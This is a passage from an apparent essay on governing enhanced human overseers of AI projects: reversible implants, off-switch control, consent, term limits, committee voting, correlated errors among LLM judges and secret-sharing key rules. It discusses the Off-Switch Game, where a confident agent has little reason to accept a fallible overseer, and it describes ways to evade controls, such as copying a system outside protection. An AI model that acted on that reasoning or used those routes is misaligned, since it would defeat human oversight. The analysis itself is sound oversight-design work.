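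A project could ask its overseer to do the same, reviewing while unenhanced the decisions she made while enhanced. Suppose that with the implant on she proposes to hide a test result from a government, and with it off she finds the proposal shocking. She can judge the proposal in both states because it depends on whether she is willing to lie, so the disagreement gives the board a good reason to wait. Now suppose that she has approved a training method because of a 200-page proof, which she can't follow with the implant off. She remembers the conclusion and being certain of it, but she can't check it any better than the board can.

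Unlike any other checker, her unenhanced self remembers what she wanted while enhanced. If she was planning to push out the auditors, she will still know it, and she may tell someone if her old scruples have come back. That could be valuable, but she may also keep quiet, because confessing would mean losing an ability she wants back. Meier and D'Sa add that patients often cannot separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because the two merge into one coherent story. An overseer who knows when the device will be switched off can reinforce that story by leaving her ordinary self a letter of arguments she knows will persuade her.

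The comparison can therefore detect only value changes that the device causes and that end when it is switched off. It misses bad intent that an overseer concealed from the start, because the intent is the same in both states. It also misses corruption by power, because the overseer still holds the office when the implant is off. An honest error in a long proof will go unnoticed too, because the overseer can no longer read the proof without the implant.

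When the two states disagree, someone still has to decide which one counts. Meier and D’Sa list five ways to proceed, and none of them transfers easily:

1. Follow the patient's usual state. An overseer's usual state would be the enhanced one, so this gives her ordinary self no power.
2. Follow the latest decision. Whoever sets the timetable for switching the device could then determine the outcome.
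3. Follow the earliest decision. This ignores anything she has learned since, which is the reason for enhancing her.
4. Record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. This gives the fullest picture, but she will always be reading them in one state or the other, with no neutral position from which to judge between them.
5. Change the options until she makes the same choice in both states.

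The last of these is the most promising for a project. The board could act only on proposals that the overseer accepts both with the device on and with it off, and ask her to find alternatives to the rest. If she wants to hide the test result with the device on but refuses with it off, she might instead propose showing it to a few officials in confidence. The rule would achieve much less for technical questions, because with the device off she could not follow the proofs. Like a board in the same position, she could only accept them all on trust or reject them all.

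### Who may switch her off

If the overseer alone controls the switch, reversal depends on her willingness to use it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has a reason to let someone else control its off switch. The agent is a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth zero to the human, and the action may be worth more or less than that.

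Suppose an overseer takes the robot's place and a board takes the human's. Her proposal is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and she thinks it has a 60% chance of being good. If she acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If she waits for a board that always judges correctly, the board allows a good proposal and stops a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6, which is 4 more than if she acts at once. If she is certain the proposal is good, the expected value is 10 whether she waits or not, so she gains nothing from letting the board switch her off.

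Real boards make mistakes. Suppose the board stops a good proposal with the same probability that it allows a bad one. The table gives the expected value of waiting for boards with different error rates.

| Her confidence that the proposal is good | Act at once | Wait, board never wrong | Wait, board wrong 10% of the time | Wait, board wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
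| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

With these payoffs, an overseer who thinks her proposal is probably good has a reason to wait only if the board is wrong less often than she expects to be. If she is 95% sure, she will accept a board that errs 4% of the time but want to bypass one that errs 6% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that human error is less damaging, with most mistakes made when little is at stake, but they also find that an agent certain of its judgement should defer only to a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

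This is a problem for the case for enhancement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to give the child an off switch. A strongly enhanced overseer might see the board much as the car sees the toddler, and she might be right about the board's ability. People who judge their own ideas as well as MIRI hopes will be very confident when they are right, and in the model this gives them little reason to submit to anyone less reliable. An overseer who is merely overconfident will reason the same way, and nobody on the board can tell the two apart.

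When the stakes are high, even a very confident overseer can do better by waiting for a fallible board. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the board, that a good approval is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −1,000. An overseer who is 99.95% confident that a proposal is good can expect a value of about 0.50 if she acts at once. If she waits for a board that is wrong 30% of the time, she can expect about 0.55, because the board still stops most bad proposals. With these values, she should accept any board that errs less than a third of the time. But this assumes that the board stops bad proposals more often than good ones. A board that stopped half of all proposals at random would lower the expected value to about 0.25.

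The robot in the model also differs from a person in wanting only what the human wants. An overseer who has developed her own aims would disable the switch even if she had many doubts about her judgement. The argument applies, at best, to an honest overseer who might be mistaken, so a project should keep the switch out of the overseer's reach.

The overseer's doctor could hold the power to reverse her enhancement, since he can tell when a shutdown is medically safe. But he owes his loyalty to her as a patient, and she may stop telling him about her symptoms if reporting them could end her career. A board outside the project avoids that conflict, but a company might be able to influence it. If the overseer then refuses to approve an AI system the company wants to release, the company can have her enhancement switched off and ask her less able replacement. Even a threat might be enough to change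 her decision, because losing the enhancement could be what she fears most. The people who can trigger reversal should therefore gain nothing from her decisions, and they should have to record in advance which events justify it, such as a seizure, a hidden meeting or a failed medical test.

### Consent and the body

The overseer's implant is equipment, but it is also inside her head. Rita Leggett's case shows what reversal can mean to the person who undergoes it. The Star-Telegram reports that doctors diagnosed her with severe epilepsy when she was three, and that by middle age she barely left the house. In 2010, aged 49, she joined a trial of an implant from the company NeuroVista that recorded her brain activity and predicted her seizures. She later said that she and the device "became one". In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money and advised the participants to have their implants removed.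 According to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted on jmason.ie (2024), she tried to buy hers, and she and her husband discussed remortgaging their house to pay for it.

The company could not safely let her keep the device, because nobody would have been left to replace the battery or deal with a fault. She reportedly agreed to the operation in the end. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) still argue in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* that removing the device deprived her of capacities for action it had given her, and they ask whether such cases raise human rights questions. If losing a device that warned of seizures can feel like losing part of oneself, losing extraordinary intelligence after several years could be much worse.

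*The ethics of explantation* describes the right to withdraw from a trial at any time as a generally accepted principle, and treats removing an implant that the participant wants to keep as a separate and difficult problem. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* says that withdrawing may include refusing to have the device taken out. *Consent in flux* proposes that investigators first ask whether the participant depends on the device or experiences it as part of herself. If so, they would weigh the danger of leaving it in against the harm of removing it. The dangers it lists are medical, such as infection, so an overseer whose device was working perfectly would have a strong claim to keep it, even if she had become a danger to others.

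Switching a device off is less invasive than removing it, but current medical practice limits this too. Meier and D'Sa say that doctors may only inform, discuss and recommend, and cannot insist that a competent patient change the settings. The law sometimes permits treating the brain without consent, however. *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act* (Pugh, Aziz and colleagues, 2019) explains how deep brain stimulation could be lawful without consent under the mental health law of England and Wales. That law applies to people with a mental disorder, and an overseer who has become ruthless may not have one. Stretching psychiatric diagnosis to cover her would set a bad precedent, because governments have locked up healthy dissidents in psychiatric hospitals.

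Newer rules on neurotechnology, as they stand, would probably also help an overseer refuse to have her enhancement removed. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which calls for free and informed consent and for the protection of mental integrity and freedom of thought. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity, and to give brain activity special protection in law. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator. These rules chiefly protect people from companies and governments that might read or alter their brains. None was designed for an overseer who accepted power over others on the condition that someone could remove her enhancement.

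### Consent given in advance

A project could ask her to agree to reversal before the enhancement begins. Ulysses made a similar arrangement when he told his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begged for release while the Sirens sang. The argument for holding an overseer to her promise runs as follows:

1. A competent adult can consent to a future intervention on her own body.
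2. She agreed to reversal because she foresaw that enhancement might change her judgement about it.
3. Her later refusal may be the very change she was guarding against.
4. The project may therefore act on her earlier consent.

An overseer's advance consent to reversal is harder to enforce than Ulysses's order to his sailors, who could see that he was out of his mind, as he had predicted. An enhanced overseer who refuses reversal will be calm, articulate, and more competent than she was when she signed the consent form. Meier and D'Sa note that under the law in England and Wales, an earlier decision cannot bind a patient who still has capacity. Letting it do so would need a new legal mechanism. The existing rule is sensible because people learn things and change their minds, and doctors should not operate on a conscious adult who is telling them to stop.

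She also could not fully understand what she was signing. Pugh draws on the philosopher Laurie Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which is radically new to a person and fundamentally changes her. She cannot know beforehand what the experience will be like, and it may alter the values she would use to judge it. Pugh thinks a reversible treatment can partly solve this problem, because the patient can try it, stop, and then decide with some knowledge of both states.

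The same method would make an overseer's advance consent more meaningful. She could use the implant for a month with no authority over AI, spend a month with it off, and only then decide whether to accept the job and its conditions, knowing how much she disliked losing the ability. Repeating this every year would show whether she still agreed. If she changed her mind, the project would find out during a planned pause rather than during a crisis. But a month's trial would tell her little about how she would feel after ten years, when the device might have become part of how she thinks and switching it off might no longer restore her old self.

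A project can avoid most of the legal and moral trouble by making an enhanced overseer's authority conditional, rather than claiming a right to operate on her or to switch off a working device against her will. She may vote and enter the laboratory only while she keeps to the agreed schedule of pauses and renewals. If she refuses one, her access ends that day and nobody touches her body. A monthly timer fits this arrangement well if she agreed to it and can have it removed when she leaves, because the board would then be declining to renew a privilege of office. The arrangement also lets an overseer who refuses reversal resign and keep everything the enhancement gave her.

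## Term limits, and the argument that the ablest should stay

Without a term limit, an overseer who met every condition of her office could hold it for life. A term limit fixes in advance the date her authority ends, however well she has done the job. Removal for cause can end it sooner, but only if somebody finds that she has behaved badly. The legal grounds for dismissing a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, are "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". An ordinary accountant can recognise malfeasance such as stealing money. But to decide whether an enhanced overseer is inefficient, a checker would have to know how well somebody could do her job.

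A term limit can be enforced by people who don't understand the overseer's reasoning, because they only need to know how long the overseer has served. It requires no evidence against the overseer, so it also removes overseers who have done nothing wrong. Whether removing them is justified depends largely on how often long service corrupts people.

### Does power change people?

Some of the best-known experiments on power have failed to replicate. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Each person then drew a letter E on their forehead. Those who recalled having power were nearly three times as likely to draw it so that it looked backwards to others, which suggested that power makes people worse at seeing another person's perspective.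 Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment with far more people in *Many Labs 3* (2016) and found practically no effect. Claims that standing in a "powerful" posture changes hormones and risk-taking also failed when other researchers tested them on a larger group.

Neither experiment gave anyone any power. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Bendahan and colleagues let leaders divide real money between themselves and their followers. A leader could choose an option that paid her more but left the group as a whole with less. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice did this more. People who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. DeCelles and colleagues had more encouraging results in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). Power made people more selfish if morality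 mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. So it is unclear how much vetting for good character would help, and none of these experiments lasted anywhere near ten years.

*Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) compares Italian towns whose mayor narrowly won another term with towns whose mayor narrowly lost. Towns that kept their mayor got worse results when they put public contracts out to bid, possibly because officials and local firms had more time to start colluding. This could happen without the mayors becoming worse people.

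A simple model shows how a term limit can reduce such risks. Suppose an honest overseer has a 2% chance each year of becoming dishonest without anyone noticing, and then stays dishonest until she leaves. Suppose also that a project has one overseer post to fill for 30 years.

| Length of service | Handovers | Share of years under a bad overseer | Chance that at least one goes bad |
|---|---|---|---|
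| 5 years | 5 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 years | 2 | 10% | 45% |
| 30 years | 0 | 26% | 45% |

If an overseer's yearly risk of going bad is constant, a term limit shortens the time a bad overseer has but doesn't change the chance that someone goes bad. This helps a lot if she needs years to build up her power, and very little if she needs one afternoon to approve an unsafe AI system. If the risk grows with service, the limit also lowers the chance that someone goes bad. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% in an overseer's first decade, 2% in her second and 3% in her third. One person serving for 30 years then has a 46% chance of going bad, while three successive overseers serving ten years each have a 26% chance that at least one does. But each new appointment gives someone with concealed bad intent another chance to get through the vetting.

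### The FBI director's ten years

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for nearly 48 years, until he died in 1972. Federal employees had to retire at 70, but Presidents Johnson and Nixon waived the rule for him, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Ten-Year Term for FBI Director* (1974). The committee worried that a director could gain so much power through long service that he became "politically unremovable".

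Kent, Hennessey and Kahn (2017) explain in *Why Did Congress Set a Ten-Year Term for the FBI Director?* that Congress also worried about directors who were too compliant with the president. Nixon's acting director, L. Patrick Gray, had given the White House daily briefings on the FBI's Watergate investigation and destroyed relevant documents. Congress might get another Hoover if it protected directors from presidents, or another Gray if it made them easier to control. In 1976 it settled on a single ten-year term. This is longer than the eight years a president can normally serve, and a director who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the president.

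The original bill allowed a second term. William Ruckelshaus, a former acting director, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that having to return to Congress for confirmation would discourage a director from acting irresponsibly. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) supports him, finding that Brazilian mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less money than mayors in their last permitted term. But voters can notice an unbuilt school, whereas a board deciding whether to reappoint an enhanced overseer could not follow the work it had to judge. The overseer would also have a reason to tell the board what it wanted to hear. A single term avoids both problems, but gives up the restraint that Ruckelshaus wanted.

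The ten-year term does not protect a director from dismissal. President Clinton removed William Sessions in 1993 after an inquiry found that he had used FBI resources for personal gain, and President Trump removed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term. Robert Mueller is the only director since Hoover to have reached the limit, and Congress extended his term.

President Obama asked for the extension in 2011, when officials feared that al-Qaeda would attack around the tenth anniversary of September 11. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *A Bill to Extend the Term of the Incumbent Director* (2011) quotes testimony from Comey, a former deputy attorney general, that "something is always lost in a transition" and that this was a potentially dangerous time for one. The committee described the extra two years as a one-time exception that would set no precedent. The Senate then confirmed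 Mueller by 100 votes to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director* (2014). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that the longer one person runs such an agency, the harder it is for that person to stay objective and for overseers to keep control.

Mueller left two years later, and the extension did no obvious harm. But Congress made the exception because he was a good director and the year was dangerous, and people overseeing the development of superintelligence might think every year is dangerous enough to justify another.

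### How presidents get round their limits

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) counts 234 occasions in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018 when a president reached the end of their last permitted term. Presidents made 60 attempts to evade the limit, of which 40 succeeded.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
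| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Get courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

No president in the study simply ignored the limit. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because anyone can see when a term limit has been violated. They point out that China's government routinely violates the constitution's free speech clause without amending it, but formally removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 so that Xi Jinping could stay. A publicly known end date therefore constrains leaders somewhat even in an autocracy, because they have to do something visible to stay past it.

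Colombia's court was the only one to stop one of these attempts to outstay a term limit, and courts helped in 30% of the cases in which a president managed to stay. Public resistance defeated most of the attempts that failed, often through broad coalitions of parties, unions, students and clergy. An enhancement project would therefore do well to publish the dates on which its overseers must leave, and to keep the power to change those dates away from the overseers and anyone who owes them a job. Secrecy would make this hard, because crowds in Burkina Faso protested only once they knew what their president was trying to do, and a secret laboratory could extend an overseer's term without the public hearing about it.

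Public knowledge may not help if the public wants the incumbent to stay. Rwanda recovered strongly under Paul Kagame after the genocide. 3.6 million people signed petitions to let him run again, and 98.9% of voters approved the change in a 2015 referendum. Rwanda is not a free country, so these figures exaggerate his support, but he probably had a lot. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limit* describes term limits as commitments that restrict a society's own ability to keep a popular leader. An enhanced overseer with an excellent record would be the kind of person such a commitment is meant to remove.

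### What rotation costs

The best evidence on the harm of losing experienced people comes from US state legislatures. Twenty-one states adopted term limits for legislators in the early 1990s, so researchers could compare them with the rest. For *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and Powell surveyed nearly 3,000 legislators from all 50 states and interviewed 22 legislative leaders in four states with limits. The limits were only just taking effect, but power already seemed to be moving from majority party leaders to governors and "possibly" to legislative staff.

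They surveyed all 50 states again in 2002, this time with Gary Moncrief, after limits had begun to force legislators out. In *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006), Carey, Niemi and colleagues report that the limits had virtually no effect on what types of people won office, but shifted influence from party leaders and committee chairs to governors and the bureaucracy. *A look at term limits* summarises a separate study by several organisations of state officials and a group of political scientists. That study also found that power had shifted to governors and the executive branch, and that legislators were less experienced.

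These surveys rely on what legislators believed about who had influence, and the states that chose limits may have differed from the rest in other ways. The evidence about staff is weaker than the evidence about governors. Still, the finding makes sense, because newcomers depend on people who know how things work. In an enhancement project, those people would be the permanent secretariat, the engineers and the AI companies. A new overseer might even ask an AI system to explain her predecessor's decisions about that system.

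A new overseer would probably learn faster than a new legislator. A project could also stagger the terms, as the US Federal Reserve does for its governors. With 20 overseers on ten-year terms, two would leave each year and 18 would remain to teach their replacements.

### Successors and former overseers

A successor of ordinary ability could not follow the work she was meant to oversee, so the project has to enhance her too, starting long before she is needed. If preparation takes 40 years, as in the earlier example of 20 two-year steps, a project with ten-year terms needs four groups of future overseers in preparation at any time. If that is too many, the project will have to prepare people faster or let overseers stay longer, and either would weaken a safeguard.

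Term limits also create a growing number of enhanced people who no longer hold office. After 30 years, a project with 20 posts would have 60 former overseers. They would keep their contacts and much of what they knew about the project's security, and they would keep all their ability unless their enhancement ended with the term. An AI company would pay a great deal to hire them. The project could make them promise not to work for an AI company for several years, and an ordinary checker could enforce this fairly well, because a job is hard to hide for long.

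It would be much harder to stop a former overseer from advising her successor in private. Vladimir Putin reached his term limit in 2008 and governed through Dmitry Medvedev until he returned to the presidency in 2012. A former overseer could likewise keep real authority after leaving office. But ruling through a successor failed in four of the six cases that Versteeg and colleagues counted, because a chosen successor can turn against his patron. In Angola, José Eduardo dos Santos handed the presidency to João Lourenço in 2017, and within two months Lourenço had dismissed dos Santos's daughter as head of the state oil company. Control should be easiest when the successor is weaker, so the project should make sure that each new overseer is at least as able as the last.

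In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) propose a softer rule for countries, which lets presidents return after a term out of office. They argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to leave under this rule, and that their rivals can grow stronger in the meantime. An overseer might also hand over more willingly if she could return. But she would then have a reason to choose a weak successor and preserve her influence, and a successor who expected her back might hesitate to report her mistakes. The softer rule is a reasonable compromise with a president who commands an army, but a project that controls access to its own buildings and computer systems should not need it.

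### The incumbent's argument

On the day her term ends, an enhanced overseer could argue as follows:

1. I understand these decisions better than anyone who could replace me.
2. The person who understands a decision best should make it.
3. The term limit gives my decisions to someone who understands them less.
4. Therefore the limit does harm, and I should stay.

The first premise may be false even if she is brilliant, because methods of enhancement are likely to improve and a successor with a newer implant might be abler than her. She has more experience, but nobody of ordinary ability can tell how much it is worth, and she is not a neutral judge of it.

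The philosopher David Estlund rejects the second premise in his book *Democratic Authority* (2008). He calls the inference from greater knowledge to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know better than her neighbour how he should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to lock his fridge. Estlund requires a justification for authority that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people will disagree about who the wisest are, and they may suspect that the wisest share some hidden bias. This suspicion seems especially fair when one team has enhanced all of them by the same method.

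Estlund's reply defeats the claim that an overseer has a right to stay, but she could instead concede that the people have the right to replace her, argue that doing so would be foolish, and ask them to extend her term by a proper vote. Obama argued for extending Mueller's term in much this way. Estlund's distinction does not answer this argument, since a patient who has the right to ignore a good doctor should usually still take the doctor's advice. The better answer is that voters cannot check the overseer's advice, and an overseer corrupted by power would give them the same advice.

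### Whether much abler people may rule the rest

Daniel Wikler's chapter *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) goes further than the incumbent's argument for staying. Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on certain farms but not in a city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit itself. Societies then restrict some of their liberties to protect them. If many people became much more intelligent and rearranged the world to suit themselves, people who are normal today might be unable to manage in it. Wikler concludes that the enhanced would then be within their rights to restrict everyone else's liberties, presumably for humanitarian reasons. Hanson (2009) quotes the chapter's central passages in *Future Incompetence*.

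Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting Civil Liberties in a Cognitively Enhanced Future*, replies from classical liberalism, the tradition that gives individual liberty priority. He argues that it lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not let enhanced people do the same to people of normal ability. This is plausible if competence is a threshold. Someone who understands a mortgage well enough to sign one is competent to do so, even if her neighbour could understand it in a second. Wikler's point about the farm and the city is that the threshold can move. If ordinary people could not buy food or see a doctor without help in the new world, it would be hard to insist that they were still competent there, and it would be fairer to ask the enhanced not to build such a world.

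Neither philosopher's position settles who should oversee AI. Wikler imagines that most people are enhanced, but an AI project would have only a few dozen enhanced overseers, in a world still suited to everyone else. Gentzel defends people's control over their own lives, but releasing a superintelligence would affect everybody, and no one has a private right to decide that. Most of us lack the competence to judge a 200-page safety proof, but we may still be competent to decide how long the person who judges it can keep her job.

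Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a more extreme case, in which an AI system far more capable than any human holds a limited public office. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Without that, the people cannot follow the ruler's reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions, and all these checks fail together. The most promising exception is the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. Rost accepts that people can do this for a central bank. But a far more capable ruler could influence the measures they used to judge it, and nobody could tell how things would have gone under someone else.

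An enhanced overseer is a less extreme case, because she is human and may be only a few steps beyond the cleverest people alive. Rost also notes that replacing personnel has no counterpart when the official is not a person. An enhanced overseer can be replaced, and replacing her gives people some of the information that Raz's test requires. If one person decides everything for 30 years, the public has no one to compare her with. If three people serve ten years each and only the second reports no problems with any AI system, somebody can ask why. The comparison is rough, since the systems will have changed too, but people can make it without having to follow a proof.

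### When an honest incumbent would go

An honest overseer can accept that she is the ablest person available and still see a reason to leave. Suppose that ten more years are worth 100 under an experienced overseer who is still sound, 90 under a sound newcomer, and −1,000 under anyone who is bad. If the newcomer has a 1% chance of being bad, the expected value of appointing her is about 79. Keeping the incumbent is better only if her own chance of being bad is below about 1.9%. The incumbent cannot establish this by examining her conscience, because someone changed by power would probably find good reasons for everything she did.

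An overseer who cares more about getting the answer right than about being the one who gives it should also welcome the handover itself. Her successor will be the first newcomer able to read her files and find her mistakes, which the board could never do. For a similar reason, US bank supervisors recommend that employees in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off each year, since fraud often comes to light when someone else does the work. The handover will not expose her mistakes if her successor has learned to make the same ones.

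Some incumbents accept limits that apply regardless of their ability. Clarence Kelley, the FBI director in 1974, recommended that directors retire at 70 whatever their health or capability, and asked Congress not to extend his own term past that age. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus, whom Rost discusses, could hold nearly unlimited power for up to six months in 458 BC but gave it up after 16 days, once he had dealt with the emergency. Rost thinks a very capable agent might likewise decide for itself to accept limits, because people's trust would help it govern well, but leaves open whether anyone could rely on this. Romans could not always rely on such restraint either, as when Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

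An honest overseer's best reason to stay would be that no successor is ready. A project can plan for this by deciding in advance to leave the post empty and approve no new AI systems until somebody qualifies. The delay does little harm if governments have halted frontier development, as MIRI wants, because the work can wait. If they have not, other developers will carry on while the post is empty, and an overseer who says she cannot be spared may be right.

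## Committees and divided authority

A project with several overseers does not have to depend on one who claims to be indispensable, and the overseers can check each other. People often confuse three ways of arranging this. A committee votes on a question, such as whether a training method is safe, because a group may be right more often than any of its members. Separate offices hold different powers, so that one sets the safety tests, another runs the computers, and a third appoints and dismisses the overseers. A k-of-n rule blocks an action until at least k of n people approve it. A committee and a k-of-n rule might both require three votes out of five, but the committee votes to find the right answer, while the rule stops one or two people from acting alone even if they are right.

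### What a majority vote adds

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states its two assumptions: every member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

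Suppose five overseers are each independently right 80% of the time. The majority is right when five, four or three of them are, and the probability of this is 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or about 94%.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases something misleads all five members at once, such as a flaw in a test that they all learned to trust. If each member is still right 80% of the time overall, each must be right in eight-ninths of the remaining cases. The majority is right in almost 99% of those, which is about 89% of all cases (0.9 × 0.99). Adding members can't raise this above 90%, because the new members would be misled in the same 10% of cases.

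| Members | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, all misled in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 9 | 98% | Just under 90% |
| 21 | 99.9% | Just under 90% |

Shared error can also make a unanimous vote less reliable than a split one. With independent errors, five overseers who all agree are right 99.9% of the time. In the example with shared error, they are right only 83% of the time, while the majority in a split vote is right 97% of the time, because a split means that nothing has misled all five. Real cases are rarely this neat, but a board whose overseers agree on everything would have some reason to worry.

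A secret ballot does not prevent shared mistakes, because people who never influence each other can still make the same ones if they have the same evidence or learned the same methods (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) extend Condorcet's result to numerical estimates. They find that larger groups do better on questions where members tend to be competent, but that a group typically stays fallible however large it gets, because circumstances sometimes mislead everyone.

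How a committee combines its members' opinions can also matter. Suppose five overseers put the chance of a catastrophe from a new system at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The average and the median (the middle estimate) are both 3%. If the most worried overseer claims 50% to get the system stopped, the average rises to 12% but the median stays at 3%. Dietrich and List prefer the median partly because a member cannot pull it towards her own view by exaggerating.

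A committee can contradict itself when it votes on connected questions. Suppose a safety argument has two premises, that the system passed its test and that any system that passes the test is safe. One overseer accepts both premises and the conclusion. Another accepts only that the system passed, and the third accepts only that passing means it is safe, so both reject the conclusion. The committee would then accept each premise by two votes to one and reject the conclusion by the same margin. Whoever chooses whether the committee votes on the premises or on the conclusion therefore decides whether it approves the system, so the project should settle this before anyone knows how the members will vote.

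### Why enhanced overseers might make the same mistakes

*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several reasons to expect shared error among enhanced people, besides the close community that an early group might form. An enhancement method might strengthen some aspects of thinking more than others. It would probably target what researchers can measure, mainly IQ, so everyone who received it might lack the same unmeasured qualities. People who volunteer for a risky new technology may also be unusually reckless or overconfident. Twenty overseers who work in one laboratory and have the same surgeon would probably be more alike than enhanced people in general.

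Nobody can measure shared error among enhanced people yet, but researchers have measured it among AI models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 130 language models with those of similarly accurate models from other developers. They adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two models that are usually right will usually agree. The more capable models still made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this pattern.

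Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but the preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family as correct 71% of the time and a more accurate model from another family as correct 67% of the time. An enhanced overseer might likewise find a colleague's argument convincing because she would have made it herself.

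Several similar judges can be worth very few independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time. A standard formula converts this loss into a number of effective votes:

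n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

A group's majority vote can also be wrong when some of its members are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

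Enhanced adults would probably be more varied than these models, since they would have grown up in different families and learned different trades. Kohli puts human annotators at between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of task. But the project would select its overseers by the same criteria, enhance them by the same method and give them the same files. It could measure how varied they remain by asking candidates hard questions with known answers, and choose people who get different ones wrong. This would work less well for alignment, where known answers are hard to find.

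### Keys that no single person holds

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is the most familiar k-of-n rule. To launch a US Minuteman missile, two officers must turn their keys at almost the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. An officer can refuse to turn her key without understanding anything about the missile.

The rule also covers the people who maintain the weapons, and demands more of them. The US Department of Defense requires at least two authorised people to be present, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. A second technician who could not tell a repair from sabotage would not meet this requirement. An ordinary official who watches an enhanced overseer edit an AI system's training code is in that technician's position, because this version of the rule depends on the second person understanding what the first is doing.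 An official who controls the power supply is more like the launch officer.

Mathematics can replace the physical keys. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret number, such as a password, so that any k out of n holders can recover it and fewer than k learn nothing. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it:

1. A dealer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, for example y = 7 + 3x.
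2. Each holder receives one point on the line, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16).
3. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7.
4. A holder with only one point can draw lines through it that cross the axis anywhere, so she knows no more about the secret than before.

If the rule requires three holders, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Larger numbers require higher-degree curves. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so someone with too few shares learns nothing about the secret.

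This protection doesn't get weaker as the overseer gets cleverer. Most encryption relies on calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly, and an enhanced mathematician might find a quick way. But too few of Shamir's shares contain no information about the password, so there is no calculation to speed up. The overseer could still get around the protection by copying the AI system to a computer the password does not protect, or by looking at the password once the others have combined their shares. The dealer knows the password, so the overseer must not be the dealer.

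An overseer who holds one of five shares and wants to start a forbidden training run could also ask the other four holders to agree. The table shows the chance that enough of them would.

| Chance that each holder gives in | 3 of 5 needed | 5 of 5 needed | Either rule, if one argument sways all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
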